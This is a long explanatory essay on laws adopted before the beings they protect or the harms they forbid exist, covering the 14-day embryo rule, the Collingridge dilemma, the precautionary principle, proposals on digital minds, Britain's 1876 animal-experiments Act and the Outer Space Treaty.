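# Laws that protected beings, or forbade harms, before they existed

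## What it means to legislate before the being or the harm exists

In 1990 the British Parliament made it a crime to keep a human embryo growing in a laboratory for more than 14 days, though nobody at the time could have done so. Greely noted in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022) that for most of the limit's history, scientists did not know how to keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. Two research groups, one British and one American, first reached day 12 or 13 in 2016, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*.

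Anticipatory protection means a law or rule adopted before the being it protects exists, before anyone can do the harm it forbids, or while that harm is still uncommon. Parliaments, treaty conferences and scientific bodies have tried it repeatedly since 1876, on behalf of laboratory animals, other planets, embryos, soldiers, octopuses and children not yet conceived. Some of these rules held for decades, and some never prevented any of the acts they forbade. Some recent American state laws do the opposite and deny legal personhood to AI systems in advance. This record is useful now because some philosophers want limits on creating AI systems that might be able to suffer, and it is unclear whether any society would adopt such limits or keep them.

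### Three situations

The phrase "before it exists" runs together three situations that differ a good deal in their politics.

Sometimes a law concerns a being that does not exist, such as the child a ban on human cloning is meant to prevent. No one can examine that child or point to an injury, and if the ban works, the child will never exist to benefit from it. Supporters have to argue from what the child's life would probably be like, or from how creating the child would affect everyone else.

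In other cases the being already exists, but no one can yet do the harm. British laboratories in 1990 had many embryos a few days old, but no one could keep one alive there into its third week. Legislators could learn a fair amount about the embryos they were protecting, and the law didn't stop researchers from doing anything they could already do.

In other cases, the harm is already possible but still rare. Someone is doing it or has the equipment to do it, so legislators have real instances to examine and people to license and inspect, and they also face opposition.

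A precedent from one situation is weak evidence about another. The embryo limit shows that a legislature will forbid an act that no one can perform, but not that it would forbid one that a profitable industry performs every day. It is also little guide to how a legislature would treat beings whose existence is in dispute.

### The forms such rules take

One statute can combine several forms. Section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* forbids anyone to create, keep or use an embryo without a licence. This is a licensing regime, which forbids an activity unless a regulator permits it and can inspect it. The section also sets a time limit that no licence can lift, bans some acts outright (such as placing a human embryo in an animal), and allows later regulations to prohibit more.

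Parliament tied the time limit to the primitive streak, a groove that appears as the embryo's cells begin to sort into layers. It added that the streak counts as present by the end of day 14 at the latest, excluding any time the embryo spends in storage. This makes the limit a bright line, which an inspector can apply with a calendar, without judging what an embryo is worth.

A ban on creation goes further than a time limit because it forbids the first step. A moratorium is an agreed or imposed pause that its makers intend to end or review. The United States government imposed one in the 2010s, when it stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments, which sought to make highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals. Some prohibitions have an exit condition, which states when they end or must be reconsidered. The simplest is a sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a set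 date unless the legislature renews it. Treaties extend a rule across borders, which matters when the people it restrains can move, but a treaty binds only the states that join it and usually relies on each to police its own citizens.

Soft law covers guidelines, funding conditions and declarations that influence conduct without being statutes or treaties. It can be effective even though it is not legally binding. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* notes that the 14-day limit is not legally binding in many places. In the United States, the limit has worked through guidelines, alongside separate rules on federal funding, according to Chan (2018) in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*. The American team that approached the limit in 2016 still stopped there.

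A rule's legal form is therefore a poor guide to whether it binds. For comparing cases, a rule is binding if it stops something that people could and would otherwise do. A guideline is binding by that test if it stops a laboratory from doing research it is able and willing to do. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) reports that the British statute carries a penalty of up to ten years in prison, but the statute bound nobody for its first quarter of a century.

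### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty facing anyone who wants to act early. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

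*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a new technology's harms are hard to predict early and hard to forbid later. The technology keeps changing, and its effects show only when people build it into products, sell them in quantity and rearrange their habits around them. By the time there is good evidence of harm, this process has usually created several incumbents, meaning firms, professions or armies that already profit from the activity and would lose from a ban.

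Anticipatory protection means legislating while an activity is easier to control but less well understood. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much lawmakers would learn by waiting. Ten years of octopus farming would produce figures on mortality, injury and disease, whereas a decade of selling a conversational AI system might produce a very large industry and leave everyone as unsure as before whether the system feels anything. The case for acting early is stronger when experience would not settle the question, because waiting lets companies become established without giving lawmakers the knowledge they lack. But the same ignorance also makes an early rule more likely to forbid the wrong thing.

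Collingridge's own remedy was to stop relying on foresight. He wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct quickly and at low cost, to keep several technical options open, and to avoid any decision they could not take in small steps. Genus and Stirling complain, with reason, that people who cite the dilemma mostly ignore this part. A ban with an exit condition fits Collingridge's advice fairly well, because lifting it restores the earlier state of affairs, but a permanent ban fits badly. Yet permission can be harder to reverse than a ban, since a government can repeal a ban it regrets, but if it regrets allowing a million new sentient beings, it still has to look after them.

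Genus and Stirling also find a gap in Collingridge's theory. He wanted the people whom a technology affects to take part in decisions about it, but never explained how to determine in advance who those people are. This is a minor problem for most technologies, but it is the main one for a being that does not exist yet or whose capacity to be affected is in dispute.

The dilemma is weaker in some fields than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments often did get control in time, notably where the technology was new but the route to harm was familiar. Control was also easier for risks from scientific research. Knowledge of these risks was very poor, but public funders could attach conditions or stop the money, and the researchers formed a small community that could argue the matter out. The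 article allows that the world may simply have been lucky in these cases. Control was harder where scientists discovered the route to harm only after a product was in wide use, as with chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer. It was also harder where one name covered a loose collection of activities, as with cloning and artificial intelligence. The article notes that researchers have easily avoided clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell work. A legal category based on an embryo's age in days almost entirely avoids this problem of definition, but "an AI system with a mind" is highly exposed to it.

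### Acting without certainty

The usual justification for acting on incomplete knowledge is the precautionary principle. It has many versions, and the most useful to a legislator is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a government may not cite the lack of full scientific certainty as its reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent it. A stricter version, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, scientists and officials at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity.

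The standard objection is that inaction carries risks too. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argued that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every available course, including doing nothing, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden. Stopping an embryo experiment at day 14 avoids one possible wrong but delays whatever researchers would have learned about miscarriage from day 15. Sunstein thinks people overlook the risks of inaction because they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains and assume that nature left alone is benign. He also says that European farmers appealed to precaution to keep out American competitors who grew genetically modified crops. A law that protects the vulnerable can also protect a trade, so it is worth checking whether an early ban does this.

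Defenders reply by narrowing the principle. The Rio wording removes only one excuse for delaying cost-effective measures, and it does not forbid risky activities. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the principle itself requires precautions to be proportionate and decision-makers to reject any rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse.

*Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (Birch 2017) applies that principle to beings whose sentience is in doubt. Birch splits it into two parts, one about evidence and one about action. The first sets a deliberately low bar. If good experiments find at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species of an order, the law should treat the whole order as sentient. Octopuses are such an order, with around 300 species. A credible indicator might be that an animal learns to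 give itself painkillers, or weighs avoiding something noxious against other things it wants. Under the second part, once the evidence clears the bar, legislators should bring the animals under protection and ask only how to do so cost-effectively, not whether the goal is worth pursuing. Birch rejects presuming every animal sentient until someone proves otherwise, because research could then hardly ever overturn the presumption.

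This refutes the charge of paralysis. Somebody must still do the weighing that Sunstein wanted, but earlier, when deciding which outcomes are bad enough to deserve such treatment. Birch concedes that anyone who thinks governments should always compare costs and benefits before acting will not accept the second part.

### Digital minds

A being has moral status when its interests count morally for its own sake. A dog has moral status on most views, but a car does not, however much its owner cares about it. Sentience, as Birch uses the term, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, and many people think it is enough for moral status. A digital mind is an AI system whose mental capacities would make it deserve moral consideration for its own sake. This definition follows *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, a post in the newsletter Meditations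 on Digital Minds, and under it intelligence alone is not enough. The idea of digital minds is much older than today's AI systems. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris 2022) traces it through the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem sooner than anyone expected.

A companion post, *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, gives the main reasons for trying to prevent the creation of digital minds, at least for a time, even though no one yet knows whether any exist. People who created digital minds soon would probably mistreat them. Measures that keep a powerful AI system under human control might wrong the system if it had interests, and not building it avoids that conflict. Prevention might also suit both people who worry about digital minds and people who do not care about them. *Ten arguments* adds that software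 is easy to copy, so a state could owe protection to more beings than it can protect.

One difficulty is that developers may profit from such systems and can move to another country. Another is that if the law penalises signs of a mind, a developer can remove the signs and leave in place whatever made them matter. Birch's low bar for evidence does not face this problem with octopuses, because they have no developer who could remove the signs. One reader of the post raised a version of Sunstein's objection, arguing that if a digital mind is as likely to have good experiences as bad ones, preventing its existence would prevent as much good as harm.

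### What to ask of each case

The first thing to establish about any precedent is what people could technically do when the rule took effect. If they could not yet do what it forbade, they gave up nothing by agreeing to it. The second is what the rule made people give up and who those people were, since restricting a few academics is a different achievement from restricting an army or an industry. It also matters how the rule defines its limit, because an inspector would have to do very different things to apply a limit counted in days and one based on human dignity. The enforcer matters too, and may be a licensing authority, a funding agency, a court or nobody in particular. The most important question, which often has no answer yet, is what happened once the forbidden act became possible and someone wanted to do it.

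The table sorts the eight cases by what was possible when each law was adopted. A few are borderline. The embryo limit could go in the first group if a 15-day-old embryo in a dish is counted as a being that did not yet exist. Octopus farming could go in the second, since no commercial farm had opened.

| Situation at adoption | Case | What was possible |
|---|---|---|
| The being does not yet exist | Bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of future children, from the 1990s | No cloned or gene-edited child existed when the first bans passed |
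| The being does not yet exist | American state laws denying AI systems personhood, 2020s | Nobody had shown that any AI system had moral status |
| The being exists, the harm is not yet possible | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No spacecraft had reached the surface of Mars |
| The being exists, the harm is not yet possible | 14-day limit on embryo research, in British law from 1990 | Embryos survived about seven days in the laboratory |
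| The harm is possible but rare | British law on animal experiments, 1876 | A small number of British physiologists experimented on live animals |
| The harm is possible but rare | Pause on recombinant DNA research, 1970s | A few laboratories could join DNA from different species; the danger was conjecture |
| The harm is possible but rare | Ban on blinding laser weapons, 1995 | Manufacturers had built such weapons; armies had not adopted them widely |
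| The harm is possible but rare | Bans on octopus farming, 2020s | Breeding in captivity had succeeded; no commercial farm had opened |

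## The British law on animal experiments of 1876

The Cruelty to Animals Act 1876 was the world's first law to regulate experiments on live animals. It was only partly anticipatory, since the animals existed and British scientists were already experimenting on some of them. But few people did such work. Hamilton reports in *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876* that John Burdon Sanderson, a leading physiologist, put the number of experimental physiologists in the country at about fifteen.

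Legislators expected animal experiments to become more common. The Royal Commission whose report led to the Act expected universities to found more chairs of physiology and to teach the subject systematically. It warned that the number of experiments at the time could "by no means be regarded as the limit" of what the law had to deal with (quoted in Holmes and Friese, 2020, *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*).

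### How the law came about

In the early nineteenth century, British scientists mostly inferred an organ's function from its structure and used vivisection (experiments on living animals) sparingly. French and German physiologists made vivisection their main method, and in the 1870s it was spreading to Britain. In 1873 Burdon Sanderson and three colleagues published a laboratory handbook for beginners that described many painful experiments without telling readers to use anaesthetics. He later said he had taken anaesthesia for granted and had not expected people outside the profession to read the book.

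Existing cruelty law protected only domestic animals, and a test case showed how little it protected even them in a laboratory. In August 1874 the French physiologist Eugène Magnan injected dogs with alcohol and absinthe in front of the British Medical Association at Norwich. Some of the doctors present were appalled and broke up the demonstration. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA) prosecuted the English doctors who had arranged it, but the magistrates acquitted them because nobody could prove that they had taken part.

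Frances Power Cobbe, a writer and social reformer, gathered more than six hundred names, including Tennyson's and Browning's, for a petition urging the RSPCA to act against vivisection. She found the society too timid, and in May 1875 Lord Henniker introduced a bill in the House of Lords at her request.

Charles Darwin had refused to sign the petition. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Darwin and vivisection*, he hated cruelty to animals but feared that a House of Commons ignorant of science would halt physiology. He wrote dozens of letters and helped draft a rival bill, which the chemist and MP Lyon Playfair introduced about a week after Henniker's. The biologist Thomas Huxley, who also worked on it, had told Darwin that humane legislation was both right in itself and the best way of "taking the wind out of the enemy's sails".

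The two bills were more alike than their sponsors' quarrel suggests. Both required anaesthetics in most cases and let the Home Secretary license exceptions. Feller's *Dog fight* argues that Darwin's version was more protective in many ways. That is fair for penalties and teaching, since Darwin's bill allowed prison sentences, which Cobbe's did not, and banned experiments for teaching. But only Cobbe's bill provided for inspectors, and without them a laboratory could have ignored the other rules.

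The government set both bills aside and appointed the Royal Commission, which heard 53 witnesses. The most damaging was Emanuel Klein, one of the handbook's authors. He said that when doing research he used anaesthetics only for his own convenience, such as to stop a dog from howling, and that he had no regard for the animal's suffering. The Act that followed was the first law of its kind, and Hamilton cites the historian Richard French's view that the Commission would not have recommended any regulation without Klein's evidence.

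The Commission rejected both abolition and self-regulation and based its compromise on anaesthesia. Holmes and Friese call the anaesthetised animal a "boundary object", something people can cooperate around without agreeing on what it means. Physiologists could continue their work, and humanitarians could believe that the animal felt nothing. The compromise ignored any interest the animal might have in staying alive. It also did nothing to limit the amount of vivisection. One witness, George Humphry, told the Commission that anaesthetics had increased vivisection by making physiologists less reluctant to perform it.

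Lord Carnarvon presented the government's bill to the Lords in May 1876. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he conceded that abuses in England were "but a feeble reflection" of those abroad. He still wanted a law because animal experimentation was growing and students were bringing home the habits of foreign laboratories. He thought a total ban would drive students abroad or into hiding.

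Carnarvon's bill banned all experiments on dogs and cats. Over the summer an increasingly organised medical lobby persuaded the government that the bill endangered British physiology, and by August the government had dropped this ban. It also removed the phrase "cruel experiments" from the bill's title, which now described the bill only as a change to the existing cruelty law. According to Hansard, Carnarvon changed the title in deference to a deputation of doctors.

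### Licences, certificates and inspectors

The Irish Statute Book's *Cruelty to Animals Act 1876* gives the final text, which barred anyone without a licence from the Home Secretary from performing an experiment "calculated to give pain" (likely to cause it) on a living vertebrate. The experiment had to aim at new physiological knowledge, or at knowledge useful for saving life or relieving suffering. The animal had to be under an anaesthetic throughout. If pain was likely to outlast the anaesthetic, or the animal had a serious injury, the experimenter had to kill it before it woke. Curare, a drug that paralyses an animal without reliably dulling its pain, did not count as an anaesthetic.

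A researcher who could not work within these conditions applied for a certificate, which waived one of them. Paget (1904), in *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals*, a defence of research, describes how the system worked in practice:

| Certificate | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| A | An experiment without anaesthetics |
| B | Letting the animal recover from the anaesthetic |
| C | A demonstration in a lecture, under anaesthetic |
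| E, or EE | Use of a dog or cat under certificate A, or under B |
| F | Any painful experiment on a horse, ass or mule |

The president of a leading scientific or medical body had to sign each application, usually with a professor of a medical subject. For certificate A, the signatories had to agree that an anaesthetic would defeat the purpose of the experiment. The Home Secretary could disallow any certificate, but the Act did not require anyone to consider whether the purpose justified the pain.

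Inspectors visited registered laboratories. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary told the Commons in 1889 that researchers kept a written record of every experiment and reported to the inspector each January. The government published yearly totals. At first it left out the names of licence holders, because it feared that opponents would harass them and that doctors among them would lose patients. The maximum penalty was a £50 fine for a first offence and £100 or three months in prison for a later one. No one could prosecute a licensed researcher without the Home Secretary's written consent.

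### From 481 experiments to 5.6 million

The Commission was right to expect growth, but it could hardly have imagined the scale.

| Year | Experiments reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1878 | 481 | Hansard (1893) |
| 1888 | 1,069 | Hansard (1889) |
| 1902 | 14,906 | Paget |
| 1911 | 95,203 | Hansard (1912) |
| 1939 | 954,691 | Hansard (1944) |
| 1958 | 3,245,990 | Hansard (1960) |
| 1965 | 4,751,060 | Hansard (1966) |
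| 1971 | 5,607,435 | Hansard (1976) |

The kind of experiment also changed. The drafters had surgery in mind, and Paget calls them "very bad prophets" because they did not foresee bacteriology. If a researcher injects a mouse with a germ, the needle prick hardly needs an anaesthetic, but the disease that follows may be painful and last for weeks. No one could keep the mouse unconscious that long. The Home Office therefore put every inoculation under certificate A, and the exception became the norm. Researchers did 86 per cent of their experiments without anaesthetics in 1902 and, based on totals in Hansard, 87 per cent in 1951.

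The anaesthesia rule still held for serious operations, where it had always mattered most. The inspector wrote in the report for 1902, which Paget reprints, that no certificate had allowed such an operation without anaesthetics, and that many injected animals never fell ill. But the rule, which was the central protection of the 1876 law, had come to cover about one experiment in seven.

The totals also overstate how much pain there was. A minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1971) that each animal counted as a separate experiment and that the Home Office took "pain" to include discomfort. It encouraged researchers to report doubtful cases. Since 1901 the returns had also included many tests that other laws required before a company could sell a vaccine or serum, so the state itself caused some of the growth. The law had been written for a handful of academics, but by 1971 commercial firms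 were conducting or paying for nearly two-thirds of the experiments.

Inspection did not keep up with the growth of animal research. In 1911 the two inspectors watched 291 experiments out of more than 95,000. In 1963 there were six inspectors for 5,932 active researchers. A committee under Sir Sydney Littlewood reported in 1965 that the Act had been "generally effective" but that its administration was short of staff and behind the science. The committee did not propose to limit the number of experiments, and the 1876 Act had never limited it. The Act controlled who could experiment, where, and whether they could operate on a conscious animal.

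### Restraint or shield

In 1953 the Home Secretary told the Commons that nobody had ever prosecuted a licensed researcher under the Act. The MP Peter Freeman replied that after 77 years and more than 50 million experiments this made the law a farce. The minister answered that it proved the opposite, because researchers obeyed the law and inspectors helped them to avoid serious breaches (Hansard, 1953). The lack of prosecutions is consistent with both views, so it cannot show which was right.

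Researchers' own complaints are better evidence that the Act restrained them, because people don't usually lobby against a rule that doesn't hinder them. An American editorial of 1882, *The Crusade against Physiological Experiment in England*, described English physiologists as working under a "repressive law" that let the Home Secretary make a licence useless by attaching conditions to it. In 1889 an MP told the Commons that scientists found the inspector far too strict. In the 1960s some scientific bodies still wanted a right of appeal against restrictions that inspectors proposed.

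The evidence that the Act shielded researchers is at least as strong. In 1881 Cobbe's society prosecuted the physiologist David Ferrier over experiments on monkeys' brains, alleging that he lacked the right licence. The society lost, but the case alarmed the profession, which founded a lobby in 1882, the Association for the Advancement of Medicine by Research. By 1883 the association was privately reviewing licence applications for the Home Office, which Hamilton says continued until 1913.

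She also writes that licences rose a hundredfold in twenty years, but the returns show a smaller increase, from 36 in 1879 to 319 in 1902. Experiments increased much faster over the same period, from 270 to almost 15,000. Even Klein had a licence in 1888, which disgusted the MP who read Klein's evidence to the Commons.

The 1876 Act also stopped private societies from prosecuting licensed researchers on their own initiative, as the RSPCA had done with the Norwich doctors. The Home Secretary looked into cases of "reprehensible" carelessness in 1955 but decided against prosecuting because, he said, nobody had meant to break the law (Hansard, 1956). Opponents of the Act called it the "Vivisector's Charter".

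Both accounts are probably right. The Act made it hard to operate on a conscious dog but easy to inoculate a hundred thousand mice, and researchers who did the latter could cite their government licence in their defence. The Act probably restrained researchers most in its first few years, before they had a say in who received licences. Later the system suited them well enough that they had little reason to seek its repeal.

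### The 1986 Act and the octopus

By 1969 the government accepted that the Act needed replacing but would not find parliamentary time for it. The replacement, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, kept the licensing system and filled its largest gap, the lack of any requirement to judge whether an experiment justified the harm to the animals. According to *Animal research in the UK* (2026), it introduced evaluation of each project, a compulsory weighing of harm against benefits, and the "three Rs": replacing animals where possible, reducing their number and refining methods so that they suffer less.

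The number of experiments had already been falling for about a decade before the 1986 Act, though the Act may have contributed to the later decline. Understanding Animal Research's *Animal research statistics* dates the peak, of about 5.5 million, to the mid-1970s and puts the total around 2000 at 2.6 million. The Home Office counted 2.54 million procedures in 2025, the lowest total under the Act. Of these, 52 per cent were experiments, and the rest involved creating or breeding genetically altered animals.

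The 1876 Act excluded all invertebrates. The 1986 Act at first covered only vertebrates too, but it let ministers add invertebrates by order, and in 1993 they added one species, the common octopus. In 2010 the European Union adopted Directive 2010/63, which protects all live cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) in research. Its preamble cites scientific evidence that these animals can experience pain, suffering, distress and lasting harm. Britain, then a member state, amended its law to match in 2012. A government edition of the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* shows each amendment beside the article of the directive that required it.

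Cephalopods gained this protection without the public uproar of the 1870s. Few laboratories used them, and the existing licensing system could cover them. The change came about a decade before Britain's 2022 sentience law and the first bans on octopus farming.

### Why American law leaves out the mouse

American doctors faced similar campaigns at about the same time and defeated them. In *The State Legislature and Vivisection*, published in January 1875, a medical journal urged readers to defend a clause in a state cruelty law that exempted properly conducted experiments. When campaigners asked Congress for a law in 1896, the American Medical Association resolved that making researchers use anaesthetics and sending inspectors to check would insult their humanity. *Vivisectionists Scared Up* prints the resolution and calls the campaigners "cranks".

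Congress did not legislate until 1966, when American laboratories were already using millions of animals. It passed the Laboratory Animal Welfare Act in response to an outcry over press reports that dealers were stealing pets and selling them to laboratories. The Act covered dogs, cats, monkeys and other primates, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits. It regulated dealers and the care of animals in laboratories, but not the experiments themselves.

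An amendment of 1970 gave the law its present name, the Animal Welfare Act, and extended it to other warm-blooded animals that the Secretary of Agriculture judged to be in use for research. The Department of Agriculture then excluded rats, mice and birds by regulation. Animal-protection groups sued, and in 1992 a federal judge ruled the exclusion unlawful. Two years later an appeals court threw the case out because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the case. In 2000 the department settled another lawsuit by agreeing to write rules for the excluded animals. Research organisations objected to the cost, and in 2002 Congress amended the Act to exclude rats, mice and birds bred for research.

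Those animals have some protection. Laboratories that take federal health funding must follow standards covering all vertebrates. *Ethics of animal research in human disease remediation, its institutional teaching* traces part of this system to a national guide of 1963, whose 1985 edition directed institutions to set up committees to review animal care and experiments. But no federal welfare law covers mice used in experiments by a private company that takes no such money. In Britain around 1970, mice and rats made up about 85 per cent of the animals in experiments, and the law had covered them since 1876.

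Timing explains part of this difference. When Parliament wrote "living animal" and excluded only invertebrates, no industry depended on mice and nobody had a reason to argue about them. By the time an industry did depend on them, Parliament would have had to vote publicly to remove their protection. American campaigners had to win protection for rodents after universities and drug companies had come to rely on them, and Congress intervened to stop the campaigners as soon as they came close to succeeding.

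American campaigners also started early, so an early start does not explain why Britain had a law at all. British doctors were more divided than American ones. Hamilton notes that Darwin and his allies had trouble winning medical support even for their own bill, since many practitioners doubted that vivisection would ever cure anyone. Britain also had Klein, and scientists of Darwin's standing who preferred a moderate law to the risk of a severe one. The American law of 1966 grew out of anger about pets stolen for laboratories, a concern that did not apply to mice.

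A law that comes late does not have to leave out animals such as mice. The European Community adopted its first directive on animal experiments in 1986, when several member states already had large drug industries, and the directive covered all vertebrates.

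## The Outer Space Treaty and the protection of other planets

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon. It forbids states from claiming territory in space, putting nuclear weapons in orbit or harmfully contaminating other worlds. Only some of these acts were possible at the time. Either superpower could probably have put a warhead in orbit. Robotic probes had landed on the Moon, and a Soviet one had probably hit Venus in 1966. But no spacecraft had reached the surface of Mars, and nobody could have settled or mined another world. By 2026, 118 countries had ratified the treaty, according to *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission* (2026).

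### How the superpowers came to agree

Lawyers were arguing about whether it was too soon for space law before anyone had put a satellite in orbit. In early 1957, seven months before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the US Navy's senior lawyer, Chester Ward, compared the task to writing a highway code without knowing how cars perform. *The Province of All Mankind*, Buono's history of American space diplomacy, contrasts this view with the lesson many people drew from the atomic bomb. Governments had failed to put the bomb under international control in the mid-1940s, and an arms race had followed. The disagreement was over the same dilemma that Collingridge described two decades later.

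Those who wanted early rules had a model in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which set territorial claims aside and banned military bases on a continent where hardly anyone lived. In September 1960 President Eisenhower proposed applying its principles to space. The talks stalled when the Soviet Union would not agree unless the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles, according to *Outer Space Treaty*, an account on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

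Meanwhile both countries were exploding nuclear weapons in space. *The Province of All Mankind* counts five American tests and four Soviet ones between 1958 and 1962. In the largest, Starfish Prime, the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962. Crowds in Hawaii watched the sky turn green, then pink, then red. The explosion filled the Earth's magnetic field with electrons that endangered satellites and future astronauts. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water.

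The test ban ended the deadlock, and Moscow dropped its demand about foreign bases. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1884, which called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. In December it adopted Resolution 1962, a declaration of legal principles. Neither was legally binding, but they became the basis of the treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes. Both superpowers submitted drafts on 16 June 1966. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the United States accepted the wider scope of the Soviet draft, which covered all of space. The US Senate approved the treaty 88 to 0.

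Both governments gained from preventing this contest. A warhead in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, whereas a missile on land or in a submarine can hit it at any time and for less money. Armed satellites would also have led to weapons to shoot them down, and then to defences against those weapons. American arms-control officials called this a "grim game". The United States could accept a ban without inspections because it thought its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

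Many scholars therefore think the treaty was easy to agree on, and that the superpowers would never have signed it if weapons in space had been useful. Soviet conduct gives this view some support. Two days before the signing, the Soviet military successfully tested its fractional orbital bombardment system, a missile designed to carry a warhead part of the way around the Earth before dropping it. Buono thinks the sceptics go too far, because lawyers had worked on the principles for a decade and developing countries had shaped the text. But the sceptics are right that the superpowers gave up little in 1967. The question of how much the treaty restrains a government that does want a weapon in orbit did not seriously arise until the 2020s.

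### What the articles forbid

The treaty, reprinted in a United Nations (2002) collection of space law, is short and mostly general. Under Article II, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. The article does not define appropriation or mention minerals.

Article IV restricts military activity much more on the Moon than in orbit. It bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, so states may still orbit spy satellites and conventional weapons, build weapons that destroy satellites, and fire nuclear missiles through space. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, it allows only peaceful activities and bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres, though soldiers may take part in scientific research. Article XII lets states visit one another's stations on the Moon, but no article gives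 anyone a right to inspect a satellite.

Article IX requires states to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and to adopt appropriate measures "where necessary". It sets no numerical limit, provides for no inspector, and does not specify what the contamination would have to harm. Article VI makes each state responsible for its private companies, which need its authorisation and continuing supervision. Any state can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

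### Weapons in orbit

As far as is publicly known, no state has ever put a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Soviet Union deployed its bombardment system but never orbited a warhead, and it abandoned the programme within twenty years. This is weak evidence that the ban constrained anyone, because missiles on the ground remained the better weapon. In the 1970s and 1980s both superpowers kept working on anti-satellite weapons, which Article IV did not ban. The ban on lunar bases has never been tested, since nobody has been able to build one.

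The orbital ban may face a real test. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites from orbit. Starfish Prime had shown how much damage such a weapon could do. A missile on the ground is not an obvious substitute for this purpose, since a bomb already in orbit could strike with less warning. That April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Space Today, a news site, reports that Russia vetoed the resolution. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russia denied planning such a weapon and argued that the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space.

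Neither side criticized the 1967 ban itself. That suggests openly breaking it would hurt a government diplomatically, but a government can endorse a ban while building the weapon.

### Territory and mining

Article II has held up well against claims to territory. American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon in 1969, but their government claimed no land. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays over one point on the ground. In 1976 several equatorial countries claimed the parts of this orbit above their territory, but other states rejected the claim and it failed.

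States have found it harder to agree on minerals. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and barred anyone from owning resources still in the ground. Its parties also promised to set up an international system to govern mining and share the benefits equitably "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The agreement was almost purely anticipatory, since nobody could mine the Moon or expected to do so soon. It took effect in 1984, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China never joined. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024 left 17 parties.

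The Moon Agreement's failure shows that people don't always readily give up what they cannot yet do. Neither superpower could mine the Moon in 1979, but both wanted to keep the right to do so. In 1967 they had given up options they did not expect to need, but under the Moon Agreement they would have had to share profits they hoped to make one day.

National laws have since moved the other way. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own resources they extract in space, while disclaiming sovereignty over the places where they extract them. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation and provide for "safety zones" around each country's operations. More than fifty countries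 had signed by mid-2025, but Russia and China had not.

Supporters compare mining in space to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Critics reply that a mine, unlike a fishing boat, occupies one place for years, and that a safety zone around it could exclude others as effectively as a border. The text of Article II supports either reading, and no court has ruled on it. Nobody has yet mined the Moon commercially, but the countries most likely to start have largely accepted the reading that permits it.

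### Protecting life that may not exist

Nobody knows whether Mars or any other world has native life. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body founded in 1958, has set limits on contamination since 1964, three years before the treaty. Space agencies call this work planetary protection. COSPAR (2026) published the current policy in January and describes it as a voluntary standard to guide compliance with Article IX.

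The policy aims to protect research into the origin and evolution of life and to prevent returning spacecraft from endangering the Earth. It does not aim to protect alien organisms for their own sake. Its strictest concern applies only during a "period of biological exploration". For Mars, this period lasts 50 years from a spacecraft's launch, and for icy worlds it lasts 1,000 years from the start of this century. If the purpose were to protect Martian microbes for their own sake, there would be no reason for protection to expire. Some people want a broader aim. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) quotes a 2008 NASA roadmap that recognised "ethical issues associated with exploration".

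Any Martian organisms still benefit from the rules, at least while scientists are looking for them. The narrower aim of protecting the search for life also gives the people bound by the rules a reason to obey them, because a team that searches with a contaminated lander may find bacteria from its own laboratory.

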